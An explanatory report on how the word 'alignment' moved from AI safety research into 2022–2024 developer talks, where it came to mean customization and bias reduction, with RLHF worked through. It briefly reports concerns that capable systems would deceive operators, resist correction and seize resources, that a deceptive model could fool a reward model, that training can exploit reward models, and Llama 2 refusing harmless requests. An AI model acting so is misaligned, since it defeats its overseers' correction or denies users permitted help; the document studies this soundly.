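# Alignment as customization and bias reduction in developer talks and tutorials, 2022–2024

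## Two meanings of alignment and how the word reached developers

Alignment means making an AI system behave as some person or group intends. The definition does not specify whose intentions count or which systems it covers, and people use the word for very different problems. A company may use it for getting its support chatbot to stay on topic, keep to the house style and not insult customers. Researchers who worry about AI systems far more capable than people use it for making sure that such systems do not act against people and that people can still correct them or switch them off.

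The researchers' use of "alignment" is older, and until about 2022 it was mostly confined to a small community. Then software developers began building products on language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Between 2022 and 2024 the word appeared in conference talks, vendor tutorials and courses for these developers, where it often meant fitting a model to a product or making its text less biased. It remains unclear how common the talk of bias was, and whether it changed what practitioners worked on or whom companies hired. Part of the background is that researchers had already broadened the word's meaning considerably before 2022, when a large audience of developers had yet to encounter it.

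### From "Friendly AI" to intent alignment

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, used to call its subject "Friendly AI". On 23 December 2014, it publicly introduced a different word, "aligned", in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, a post presenting its new research agenda. The agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

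Soares and Fallenstein worried that a very capable system would by default have a reason to take resources that people are using, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Its operators would object and try to change it. A changed system would no longer pursue the old goal, so the system would also have a reason to deceive its operators and resist correction. Soares and Fallenstein therefore proposed studying how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify goals that are actually beneficial, and how to keep the agent cooperating while its programmers fix the inevitable mistakes in the first version.

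Soares and Fallenstein did not think that testing would be enough. They cited a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a search that breeds and selects candidate designs) to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found that solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant, and nobody would have learned that it existed. Soares and Fallenstein expected far stranger surprises from systems more intelligent than their designers.

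It is less certain where MIRI got the word. One contributor to the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined* recalls that the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested it to the institute in 2014. According to this contributor, drafts of the agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Another contributor asked Russell about it at an event, and he denied coining the term. Both reports could be true, since Russell may have passed on a term he didn't invent. The first contributor also recalls that MIRI preferred plain "alignment" to Russell's "value alignment" because it didn't want readers to mistake one part of the problem, teaching a machine what people value, for the whole.

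The word then took several years to become the name of a field. In the discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the researcher who writes as davidad traced its spread through dated examples. Paul Christiano, later one of the best-known researchers on the subject, was using the word in 2016 but still preferred "AI control" for the problem he worked on. He renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment" sometime before 2018. A newsletter adopted the name in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, did so in July. Wikipedia's editors retitled their material in April 2020, and Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* followed that October. This is one participant's account, and it covers what things were called, not who read them. Still, every example before 2020 comes from the research community, which is consistent with few developers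 having had reason to know the word.

Christiano also gave the word a definition that no longer depended on superintelligence. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on risks from AI, he said he meant "intent alignment", the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do".

MIRI's 2014 definition applied to systems smarter than people and required their goals to be beneficial, but Christiano's has neither condition. It applies to any system that one can sensibly describe as trying to do something, and it refers to what "you" want, whoever "you" are and whether or not the wish is a good one. An assistant that misreads a request while trying to carry it out would still count as aligned, but one that understands the request perfectly and pursues something else would not. Christiano was still discussing existential risk with Filan, and had just said that a world that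 failed completely at alignment would probably not be as bad as a barren earth, but would be pretty bad. Outside that conversation, though, the definition easily fits a customer-service chatbot.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

By 2021 language models could attempt almost any task that a person could put into words, which gave researchers real systems to study rather than hypothetical ones. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless.

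They defined each word by how an assistant should behave. A helpful assistant attempts the task, asks for details it lacks and redirects badly conceived requests, such as one to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant is accurate and calibrated, so the claims it makes with 80 percent confidence should be right 80 percent of the time. A harmless assistant refuses to help build a bomb, takes care with sensitive advice and avoids being offensive or discriminatory, "either directly or through subtext or bias". On this account, reducing bias was a small part of alignment, covered in one line under harmlessness.

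The word "laboratory" in the title refers to Askell and colleagues' plan to establish an aligned baseline on existing models first. If they succeeded, they could try to break the methods and study whether they held up in larger models. If they and others kept failing, the failures would show where the hard parts were and would be a reason for more caution in building and deploying large models. Askell and colleagues wrote that existing models were already hard to understand, predict and control, and that the same difficulties might be devastating in more powerful systems. They also shared the concern of some of the researchers most worried about alignment, who expected the problem to change in kind as systems grew more capable. An offensive answer from a 2021 assistant was therefore both a harm to somebody at the time and evidence about a problem they expected to grow.

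In an appendix they considered a fourth word, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to people's feedback and carries out instructions as people meant them. They likened this to corrigibility, the research community's term for a system's openness to correction, which had been one of MIRI's central concerns. They reasoned that an assistant that ignores correction is already less helpful and more harmful, so the existing criteria implied the fourth, although it might deserve separate attention. The word stayed in the appendix, so anyone who learned only the three-word version could easily see that it covered offensive text but had to infer that it also covered correction.

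Alignment methods had also come to resemble developers' everyday work. The simplest technique that Askell and colleagues tested was a prompt of about 4,600 words, placed before the user's request, that contained 14 fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant. Developers already steered commercial models by putting a few examples in the prompt.

### OpenAI puts alignment into a product

Many of those developers were customers of OpenAI, which had released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI sold access to the model through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive its reply. By March 2021, more than 300 applications ran on GPT-3 and tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021).

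Two announcements reached this audience about six weeks apart. OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application*, published on 14 December 2021, told developers that they could now fine-tune the model, that is, continue its training on their own examples. Fewer than a hundred examples were enough to see a benefit. Keeper Tax, a service that finds tax deductions for freelancers, added around 500 examples a week and raised its accuracy from 85 to 93 percent. This is a clear case of fitting a model to a product, but OpenAI called it customizing and tailoring and did not use the word "alignment" in the announcement.

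OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, published on 27 January 2022, uses the word "alignment" throughout. In it, OpenAI introduced a family of models called InstructGPT and made them the default on its API. OpenAI explained that GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to safely perform the task a user wants. "In other words, these models aren't aligned with their users." OpenAI added that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. Developers who called the default model now got an aligned one, even if they had never heard of the research.

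An example from the accompanying research paper shows what the company meant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked both models, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more writing assignments, a plausible continuation if the request is one item on a page of exercises. InstructGPT began the story. Ouyang and colleagues said that they wanted models to act in accordance with the user's intention, and they counted two kinds of intention: explicit ones, such as the instruction itself, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and not being biased or toxic. They took over the words helpful, honest and harmless from Anthropic. (Christiano and Askell are both among the paper's authors, so the borrowing took place within a fairly small circle.)

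The older concern also appears in the paper. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they wanted methods that would also work on future AI systems, and they conceded that improving current models does not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones. Working on current models did, however, give them quick evidence about what works. The January announcement to customers contains almost none of this. It refers to "current and future models" near the end, in a sentence about safe and helpful language tools, and otherwise discusses instructions, made-up facts, toxicity and the preferences of the people who rated the answers. So by early 2022 the same company was already presenting a narrower version of alignment to developers than to researchers.

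OpenAI's researchers distinguished alignment from customization by purpose. In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues observed that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data, but to get good performance on their own use case rather than to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. But a developer looking at the two announcements would have seen little difference, since both described extra training on examples from people that made the model more reliable at the job. That similarity could easily lead somebody to teach both under one name.

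### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

InstructGPT was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one rates highly. RLHF is part of what developers call post-training, which is all training after a model's initial training on large text collections. Most later explanations of alignment for developers draw on RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues carried it out in three steps, with about 40 contractors whom they called labelers.

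In the first step, the labelers wrote demonstrations of how a good assistant would answer prompts, some their own and some submitted by customers. Ouyang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model already behaves like an assistant, but this training included no examples of answers to avoid.

For the second step the labelers ranked. The model produced between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a labeler put them in order from best to worst. Ranking is quicker than writing, and a single ranking yields many comparisons, 6 pairs from four answers and 36 from nine. With rankings on about 33,000 prompts the researchers trained a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r, as a score. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

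loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where r_preferred is the score of the answer that the labeler liked better, r_rejected is the score of the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. One can read σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) as the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would choose as the labeler did. If both answers score the same, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred answer is ahead by 2 points, the probability rises to about 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores hard in the other direction. Only differences matter. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by hand, at the average score of the labelers' own demonstrations.

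The third step is the reinforcement learning. The model from step one receives a fresh prompt (there were about 31,000 of these, all from customers), writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model. An algorithm called PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, then adjusts the model so that answers with high scores become more likely. Left alone, this goes wrong. The reward model is only an approximation of the labelers, and a model that pursues its score without restraint will find odd answers that score well and that no person would like. So the researchers subtracted a penalty:

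reward = r − β · log( P_new / P_start )

Here P_new is the probability that the model in training assigns to its answer, P_start is the probability that the model from step one assigns to the same answer, and β sets how strict the penalty is. If the new model is ten times as likely as the old one to give some answer, the answer loses about 2.3β points, because the logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. The change is worthwhile only if the reward model, which represents people's preferences, scores the answer at least that much higher than the alternatives. In their final version, Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some of the original training on internet text, because otherwise the model got worse at a number of standard language tasks, a decline that researchers call an alignment tax.

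OpenAI said the whole procedure used less than 2 percent of the computing and data that had gone into GPT-3's initial training.

### One procedure and four meanings

Neither formula refers to helpfulness, bias, a company's style or human control. What people want affects training only through the choice of prompts, the demonstrations and the labelers' judgments about which answer is better. If the preferred and rejected answers in every pair were swapped, the same mathematics would train a model to give the answers that people disliked. Askell and colleagues warn that progress in aligning AI with human values does not depend on which values people choose, so efficient techniques could equally serve misinformation, censorship or oppression.

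Ouyang and colleagues openly described whose judgments shaped InstructGPT. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, OpenAI picked these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which skewed the group toward the company's networks. A customer's wishes can also differ from those of the people who use the customer's product, as when a company wants a model that keeps users on its platform for as long as possible. The order of priorities was also a choice. The labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

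Because the procedure is open in this way, speakers who mean quite different things by "alignment" can all explain it with the same three-step diagram. Four meanings cover most of their uses of the word. This division is a working scheme made for this report to sort talks and teaching materials, as the field has no agreed list.

| Meaning | What the work aims at | The answer a labeler would prefer |
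| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Very capable AI systems do not act against people, and people can still correct or stop them | The one that accepts correction or leaves the decision to a person |
| Customization | A model's output fits the needs, style or rules of a product, company or user | The one in the company's tone and within its rules |
| Bias reduction | A model's output is less prejudiced, toxic or offensive | The one without the stereotype or the insult |
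| Instruction following | A text predictor becomes an assistant that does what people ask | The one that carries out the request |

The fit is better in some rows than in others. Customization, bias reduction and instruction following all concern output, which a labeler can compare. The control meaning is partly about what a system would do in situations no labeler has seen, and whether it behaves well for the right reasons. Soares and Fallenstein feared systems with an incentive to deceive their operators. Such a system could give the same pleasing answer as a sincere one, and the reward model would score both answers the same. Some answers are also hard for people to judge. Ouyang and colleagues mention summaries of whole books, which a labeler could check properly only by reading the book. They therefore called RLHF a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems.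 A talk that presents RLHF as the solution to alignment may be roughly right about how an assistant responds to users but quite wrong about control.

The bias-reduction row involves both bias and toxicity, which are different problems. Bias here means systematic differences in how a model describes or treats social groups. Toxicity means insulting, hateful or abusive text, and researchers usually measure it with an automatic classifier that scores each passage. A model can have either problem alone. It might politely describe every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man, or it might abuse all its users alike. Developers' materials often don't distinguish between them, but the difference matters for any claim that alignment reduces bias, because InstructGPT improved slightly on toxicity and not on bias.

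A single talk may use several meanings of alignment. A developer advocate, a company employee who teaches outside developers about the company's tools, might define alignment as following instructions, illustrate it with a less offensive answer, show the audience how to adapt a model to their own product, and close with a remark about superintelligence. Filing that talk under one heading would misdescribe it, so it is more informative to record every meaning it uses and note which ones the examples and practical advice address.

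That last question is about framing, which means presenting a subject in a way that selects some aspects as the problem and so suggests certain remedies. Framing need not involve any false statement. Suppose two speakers show the same screenshot of a chatbot insulting a customer. One presents it as a fault in the product, which suggests remedies such as a content filter, cleaner training data and another round of labeling. The other presents it as a sign that nobody can yet reliably determine what a model will do, which is more likely to make the audience think of catastrophic risk (very large and possibly irreversible harm from AI, including loss of human control) and of research on how to prevent it. Both speakers could have opened with the same definition of alignment. A recording of either talk cannot establish what listeners afterwards believed or did at work.

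## Conference talks that presented alignment as customization and bias reduction

On 18 April 2023, Erin Mikail Staples and Nikolai Liubimov gave a half-hour talk on RLHF, *Improving Machine Learning from Human Feedback*, at PyCon DE & PyData, a Python conference in Berlin. Staples was the senior developer community advocate and Liubimov the chief technology officer at the company behind Label Studio, an open-source tool for labeling data. Staples and Liubimov (2023) treated fitting a model to somebody's needs and reducing its bias as more or less the same task.

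Staples opened with a joke about the Terminator, telling the audience that her parents asked her every day whether she was building the next one and that she answered, "Mom, I'm not." Her slide read "We will not be creating Terminator here." In PyCon DE's transcript, she adds that AI isn't taking over the world and that the talk is about the opposite, making machine learning "just a little bit more human". The joke took a few seconds, and neither speaker returned to the subject. It still helped to frame the talk, because it treated loss of control as something parents worry about and left bias as the problem for professionals.

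Staples described that problem as "internet-scale biases", which models pick up from training on the internet. Her examples included gender, racial and sexual bias, but also poor data quality and limited applications. A later list of known limitations included racial, gender and religious bias along with harmful speech, out-of-date data and the need for large computers. Only some of these are bias in the sense of treating social groups differently. For example, a model that lacks information about a company's products has limited applications, but that isn't prejudice. Grouping these problems together made it easier to offer a single remedy.

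Staples contrasted that remedy, RLHF, which changes the model itself, with prompt engineering, which works around the model's limitations. With RLHF, she said, "one can align model output directly with one's specific needs" at a fraction of the original cost. The sentence on her slide also included "while reducing bias", which she didn't say aloud. Nothing in the RLHF procedure connects meeting a company's specific needs with reducing bias, since those needs may not include less stereotyped text.

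The example that followed was about detail. A model asked what a dog is gives two answers, "a furry animal" and "a furry animal with four legs and a tail". Annotators score the longer answer higher because the goal here is detail, and training on their scores should make the model's answers more detailed. Staples called the longer answer more accurate, although both are true of most dogs. It's a good teaching example because anyone can see why the longer answer scores higher. But it involves no social group, and a developer could not learn from it how a labeler should recognize a biased answer or how to check afterwards that the model had become less biased.

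Liubimov then went through the same steps in a notebook, a document that mixes runnable code with explanations. He generated pairs of answers with a small model and imported them into Label Studio, which has a template for choosing between two outputs. He suggested inviting friends to help with the labeling. The reward model trained on these choices then replaces the labelers because, he said, paying people to label throughout would cost too much and a reward function doesn't complain about working schedules.

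RLHF needs human comparisons, and Liubimov's company makes a tool for collecting them, so the talk moved easily from internet-scale biases to the product. This commercial interest is no reason to think the speakers were wrong. Staples also spoke briefly about problems with RLHF, showing a slide that read "Humans ruin everything." She warned that poorly trained annotators can make a model optimize for the wrong thing, and recommended comparing annotators' scores and keeping them informed and motivated.

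During questions, somebody asked how much feedback a good result takes. Liubimov answered that a narrow domain doesn't need a huge amount, but that getting rid of biases or harm may take more labeled data. This is more careful than the claim on the slide. It implies that bias reduction is a separate job with its own data needs, and a team could easily skip that job once the model suits its product.

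When asked about using several annotators, Staples gave the example of a restaurant that wants to sell only pineapple pizza and picks only pineapple lovers as its annotators. She thought this would badly skew the data, and recommended a diverse group. But if the aim is to fit the model to the restaurant's specific needs, the pineapple lovers are arguably the right people to ask. Neither speaker remarked on this conflict between customization and diversity.

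Staples and Liubimov had promised more about bias in their conference abstract (2023). They planned to present a newer technique in which annotators write feedback instead of ranking answers. They cited New York University researchers who had brought GPT-3 to roughly human-level summarization with only 100 samples of such feedback, and they credited such advances with "accuracy and bias reduction". However, skill at summarizing is not evidence about bias. They also listed response preference, truthfulness, toxicity and how well results generalize as measures of success for RLHF in general, but none of these measures bias. The transcript doesn't mention written feedback, perhaps because half an hour was too short.

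### Bias as a subject of its own in 2022

A year earlier, two of the three talks on the same conference's ethics track were about bias (PyCon DE's *Ethics*, 2022). Staples and Liubimov spoke on the machine learning and statistics track instead. Neither of the 2022 speakers on bias used the word "alignment", but both discussed bias in much more detail than Staples and Liubimov did.

Sonam Pankaj's talk *Biases in Language Models* concentrated on measuring bias. Finnish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and Pankaj showed a machine translation from Finnish in which the leader became "he" and the person looking after the child became "she". Pankaj then gave BERT, a language model that can fill in missing words, a sentence about a lawyer and a designer with the designer's pronoun hidden. BERT gave "he" a weight of 0.4 and "she" 0.16. Pankaj reported that the weight of the male pronoun fell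 to 0.01 after fine-tuning on gender-neutral data. That figure alone doesn't show that the model had become balanced, because balance also depends on the weight of "she". Pankaj also described a research paper that found that one popular remedy hides gender bias instead of removing it.

In *The Myth of Neutrality* (2022), the machine learning engineer Stefanie Stoppel asked what would count as fair. She imagined 20 people applying for 10 jobs in IT. Four are women, one of whom has a relevant degree, and 16 are men, 10 of whom have one. An employer could give women and men the same chance of a job by hiring two women and eight men. In Stoppel's illustration, both women hired this way lacked the degree, and the woman who had it was not hired. The employer could instead give only qualified applicants equal chances, and hire the one qualified woman and nine of the ten qualified men. Or it could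 insist on equal numbers of women and men, but then it could hire only four of each, leaving two jobs empty.

Some of these standards are incompatible, Stoppel told the audience. PyCon DE's transcript also contains her conclusion, that fairness "is inherently a political decision" and that the few people who develop AI systems shouldn't make it alone. Her argument applies directly to the words "while reducing bias" on the 2023 slide. Before anyone can label data for that purpose, somebody has to choose which differences between groups are the problem, and Staples and Liubimov did not discuss who that should be. (Stoppel made a Terminator joke as well. She hadn't seen one yet, she said, although researchers had believed until the mid-1970s that fully intelligent machines were coming. So a speaker could wave the Terminator away without having any view about alignment.)

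Researchers were already using "alignment" for some of the same problems. On 28 April 2022, about two weeks after the Berlin conference, Ethan Perez of New York University gave a seminar at Stanford titled *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences* (Perez, 2022). He argued that the usual training on internet text is "misaligned with human preferences" because the models produce misinformation, offensive jokes and people's contact information.

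By April 2023 Staples was using the researchers' verb. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and she reminded her audience that people had struggled to get into a talk on it the day before. Developers plausibly picked up the vocabulary of RLHF as they became interested in it, but a handful of talks is too little evidence to establish when or why usage shifted.

### Training a summarizer to sound neutral

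Sinan Ozdemir, a startup founder who wrote a practical handbook on language models, taught alignment at ODSC, the Open Data Science Conference. He introduced one of his workshops in his newsletter, AI Office Hours, as *Harnessing LLM Alignment*. He defined alignment broadly as getting an AI system to do what a person wants. He said developers often need a model that does the tasks relevant to their business or project, rather than one that answers everything. He also thought the feedback for training such a model did not have to come from people.

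Ozdemir's example was a program that summarizes news articles. He wanted FLAN-T5, a fairly small open model, to write summaries that were grammatical and neutral in style. Neutrality is hard to express as a formula, so he used an existing sentiment classifier, which sorts text into negative, neutral and positive. The classifier computes a raw score for each category, called a logit, which can be below zero and is normally converted into a probability. Ozdemir kept the raw score for "neutral" and tested it on three short phrases.

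| Text | Neutral score |
| --- | --- |
| "hello" | 0.85 |
| "I love you!" | −0.75 |
| "I hate you" | −0.57 |

A second classifier scores grammar, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two:

reward = w₁ · (grammar score) + w₂ · (neutral score)

The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each quality counts. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and all three phrases get a grammar score of 1. Then "hello" gets a total score of about 0.93, "I hate you" about 0.22 and "I love you!" about 0.13. In each round of training, FLAN-T5 summarizes a batch of articles, the two classifiers score the summaries, and PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, makes high-scoring summaries more likely. As with InstructGPT, training also penalizes large departures from the original model.

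This is alignment in Ozdemir's sense because the training moves the model toward a tone somebody wants. It differs from reducing toxicity because "I love you!" scores lower than "I hate you", so training would reward affection less than hatred. That may be reasonable for news summaries, where neither belongs, but a team would be wrong to treat the same reward as a measure of harmlessness.

The reward also doesn't measure whether a summary is true, because both classifiers take only the summary as input, not the article. A false summary in correct and colorless English would score as high as a true one, and only the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps the model summarizing the article. Bias between social groups could also survive. A summarizer might mention a suspect's ethnicity for some groups and omit it for others, in the same flat tone.

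Ozdemir described the rise in both scores on held-out articles as subtle, and reported that the model's ability to summarize had stayed about the same. As an example of the new style, he said the trained model used words like "announced" where the original had used words like "scrapped". The new wording may be more neutral, but it might no longer make clear that something has ended. He measured the improvement with the same two classifiers that had supplied the reward, and they could not have detected a loss of that kind.

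He returned to the example in an interview at ODSC East in Boston in late April 2024, which the podcast SuperDataScience released as *Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). He called the concept of alignment "a bit nebulous". When the host, Jon Krohn, asked what it would mean to train a model without alignment, Ozdemir replied that OpenAI generally uses the word to mean that a model answers the question and is also helpful and not harmful. He considered these two separate ideas. He thought that people usually take training without alignment to mean training a model for one specific task, but that in some ways even this could count as alignment, because the model then performs in an expected manner. Under a definition this broad, it is hard to think of any deliberate training that would not count as alignment.

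Ozdemir's practical advice was narrower than his definition. When Krohn suggested choosing a model from a company that had put a lot of effort into alignment, Ozdemir asked how one would quantify that. He wanted developers to decide what they were aligning a model to, find a way to measure it, and find or build a data set. Even a chatbot's "fun mode" needs somebody to define fun. This is good advice for tone or factual accuracy, which a team can quickly test on a thousand examples. It is much harder to follow for alignment in the sense of control, which is partly about situations that nobody can yet create for a test. A developer who worked only on problems that already had data sets would probably never work on control.

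### Karpathy's case for RLHF

On 23 May 2023, five weeks after the Berlin talk, Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, explained the same training procedure in "State of GPT", a talk at Microsoft Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference. The transcript does not contain the word "alignment", which OpenAI had done much to popularize.

Karpathy (2023) said that the initial training on internet text takes about 99 percent of the computing, and mentioned in passing that the people who write the example answers follow long instructions to be helpful, truthful and harmless. He then asked why developers should use RLHF when fine-tuning on good answers already produces a working assistant. His first answer, which he admitted was not that exciting, was that "it just works better". People comparing answers tend to prefer those from models trained with RLHF.

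Karpathy said that the field had not agreed on a reason, but suggested that judging is easier than producing. A contractor may not be very good at writing a haiku about paperclips but can still pick the best of several. Comparisons therefore make better use of people's judgment than demonstrations do. He also said that models trained with RLHF give less varied output, so for a task such as inventing new Pokémon names he still preferred a model that had only had the initial training.

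Near the end of his talk, Karpathy listed the limitations of the models that developers could use at the time. Bias came first, followed by made-up information, reasoning errors, gaps in recent knowledge and vulnerability to several kinds of attack. By his account, the best of these models had already been through RLHF. He thus presented bias as something developers should expect to find after RLHF, whereas Staples and Liubimov had presented it as something RLHF reduces. To deal with these limitations, he recommended low-stakes applications, human oversight in every case, and "copilots" that make suggestions rather than autonomous agents.

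Karpathy wanted people to check the output because models make mistakes, and said nothing about systems that might resist being checked. In practice, his advice still overlaps with the control meaning of alignment, since a person who approves each action can also refuse it.

Karpathy also disagreed with the Berlin speakers about who should attempt RLHF. Staples had told her audience, with some pride, that they had seen a model trained in ten minutes. Karpathy called RLHF research territory, unstable and hard for beginners, and advised developers against implementing it themselves. He would first try detailed prompts on the best available model and consider fine-tuning only when prompts stopped helping. Liubimov had described his demonstration as a toy, so the two accounts are compatible, but a developer who took Karpathy's advice would mostly leave RLHF, and most decisions about whose preferences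 counted, to the company that supplied the model.

### Harm, helpful code and the freedom not to refuse

By 2024 some speakers were telling developers explicitly that "alignment" had several meanings. That February, Philipp Schmid of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains software for training them, spoke at an online conference called AI in Production. In *From Research to Production*, Schmid (2024) explained that for products like ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, alignment mostly means preventing harmful output, and that this training produces replies beginning "as a language model I cannot". He added that developers could use the same techniques to make answers better.

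Schmid's example of a better answer came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A user had asked whether a prediction tool could forecast several quantities at once. One correct reply suggested methods in plain text, and another linked to the documentation and included code. Schmid said that, as a developer, he would always prefer the one with code, and training on such preferences can push a model toward similar answers. This example is much more realistic than the one about the dog, but neither is about bias.

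When a listener asked how alignment differs from fine-tuning, Schmid said that aligning a model is technically fine-tuning it. He said researchers mostly use "aligning" for teaching a certain behavior, such as being less harmful, but the same techniques work equally well for making a model include code in every answer. In reply to another question, he said safety is very important in an application open to the public, but the situation might be different inside a company. He mentioned Hugging Face's tools for detecting bias in data sets in that reply, separately from his explanation of how to align a model.

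*Aligning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, a set of undated slides by Lewis Tunstall and Edward Beeching, puts the question "Why align?" above an example in which a chatbot is asked whether pineapple on pizza is a crime. The model's answer before alignment is that it is a criminal act under the Geneva Convention, and its answer after alignment is that it is a matter of personal taste. Tunstall and Beeching present alignment as the stage after fine-tuning on example answers. The method they teach, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Developers who learned the word this way would know where alignment comes in the training process and could use it to train in almost any preference.

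Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, gave a more historical account in *Aligning Open Language Models*, a talk for a Stanford course in April 2024, on the day Meta released its Llama 3 models. He defined alignment as "training a model to mirror a user's desires", by any training objective. He then described a case in which users' desires conflicted with a developer's idea of safety. Meta's earlier Llama 2 had refused to tell users how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a program. Their complaints started a wider argument over whether a chat model should put safety or the user's instructions first. Lambert thought the answer would vary by organization and by individual, and said he had no clear solution.

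One response was a popular class of "uncensored" models, whose makers removed refusals from the training data. Lambert said they were trying to make models "unbiased" against refusing. Staples and Liubimov had presented human feedback as a way to correct unwanted bias from the internet, but the makers of uncensored models thought the bias came from other people's alignment training. When a listener asked about the future of alignment, given how easily people can undo safety training, Lambert replied that safety "is not the only thing that matters". RLHF also makes people like a model more and improves its handling of code and mathematics. He wanted better ways to personalize models for individual users, too.

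Only short descriptions of the remaining talks survive, and in several of them the stated purpose differs from the actual subject. Gerald Shen and Jimmy Zhang of the chip maker NVIDIA spoke at the PyTorch Conference in San Francisco on 18 September 2024. Their abstract (Shen and Zhang, 2024) opens by calling alignment with human values and preferences essential for making models safe and helpful. The rest is about their software for training very large models, on which RLHF ran close to seven times faster after their improvements. They hoped it would let the community "customize, fine-tune and align" models at any scale. Human values are the stated reason for the work, but the engineering problem is speed, and the improvements speed up training for any preference.

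A speaker from IBM Research at PyData Vermont on 29 July 2024 presented InstructLab, an open-source project that lets outsiders contribute skills and knowledge to a shared language model. Contributors add material, the software generates training examples from it, and the model learns to do more. The abstract, PyData's *Open Source Community Instruction-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), uses "alignment" only in the full name of the method, Large-Scale Alignment for ChatBots. At the same event, McElaney (2024), who led IBM's developer programs for open-source AI, offered a talk on how bias arises in machine learning and how to overcome it. The two IBM talks at this small conference thus treated bias as a separate subject from alignment.

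Son The Nguyen, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois Chicago, came closer to combining ethics and technique in a talk at PyData Global on 4 December 2024. *Improve LLMs Alignment with Complete and Robust Preference Data* (Nguyen, 2024) addressed a weakness of preference training. The records of what people prefer have gaps, because nobody compares every pair of answers, and some entries are wrong or malicious. Nguyen proposed a way to recalibrate such data and promised more reliable, "ethically aligned" systems. Better records would make a model follow its labelers more faithfully, but whether that is more ethical depends on the labelers.

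A proposal for a developer conference in Barcelona went furthest in separating alignment from any particular values. Dev BCN's *Aligning DeepSeek R1* describes a talk on how to "re-align" a model so that it has a different bias but keeps its abilities. The speaker's company had retrained versions of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model to bring them closer to Meta's Llama. Other examples were to include two academic experiments, RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT. Bias here means political slant, which is not quite the same as treating social groups differently, and alignment replaces one slant with another. The proposal dates from 2025, since DeepSeek released R1 that January, and the page still carries an invitation to vote for the talk, so it may never have taken place.

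### Sorting the talks

The table sorts these talks by the four meanings set out earlier. It lists the meanings each speaker mentioned separately from what the examples or practical advice were about. Refusing to help with something dangerous appears as "preventing harm" because it fits none of the four meanings well. It isn't bias or toxicity, and it needn't involve very capable systems or loss of control.

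| Talk | Meanings the speaker brought up | What the examples or advice were about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staples and Liubimov, April 2023 | Customization, bias reduction | Customization: more detailed answers |
| Karpathy, May 2023 | Instruction following, without the word "alignment" | Using an assistant well, with a person checking it |
| Ozdemir's workshop, in AI Office Hours, undated | Instruction following, customization | Customization: neutral summaries |
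| Ozdemir's interview, in SuperDataScience, April 2024 | Instruction following, customization, preventing harm | Choosing a goal that one can measure |
| Schmid, February 2024 | Preventing harm, customization | Customization: answers with code |
| Tunstall and Beeching, undated | Instruction following | A sensible answer to a silly question |
| Lambert, April 2024 | Customization, instruction following, preventing harm | Building open chat models that people like |
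| InstructLab, in PyData, July 2024 | Instruction following, customization | Adding skills and knowledge |
| Shen and Zhang, September 2024 | Human values in general, customization | Faster training |
| Nguyen, December 2024 | Human values in general | Repairing preference data |
| R1 proposal, in Dev BCN, 2025 | Customization, to a political slant | Replacing one slant with another |

Bias reduction appears only in the first row, and even there the worked example was about something else. Customization appears in most rows, though some placements are debatable. Schmid's preference for code, for instance, could count as instruction following, since a good assistant would guess that a programmer wants code. "Human values in general" could cover any of the four meanings, and the two-paragraph abstract is too short to settle which.

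These talks were selected from searches for alignment, RLHF and bias, so all three come up often, and the selection favors conferences that publish abstracts and transcripts. The table shows that developers heard these framings from people with some standing in the field, but its rows can't be counted to estimate how common any framing was or what share of talks on language models mentioned alignment at all.

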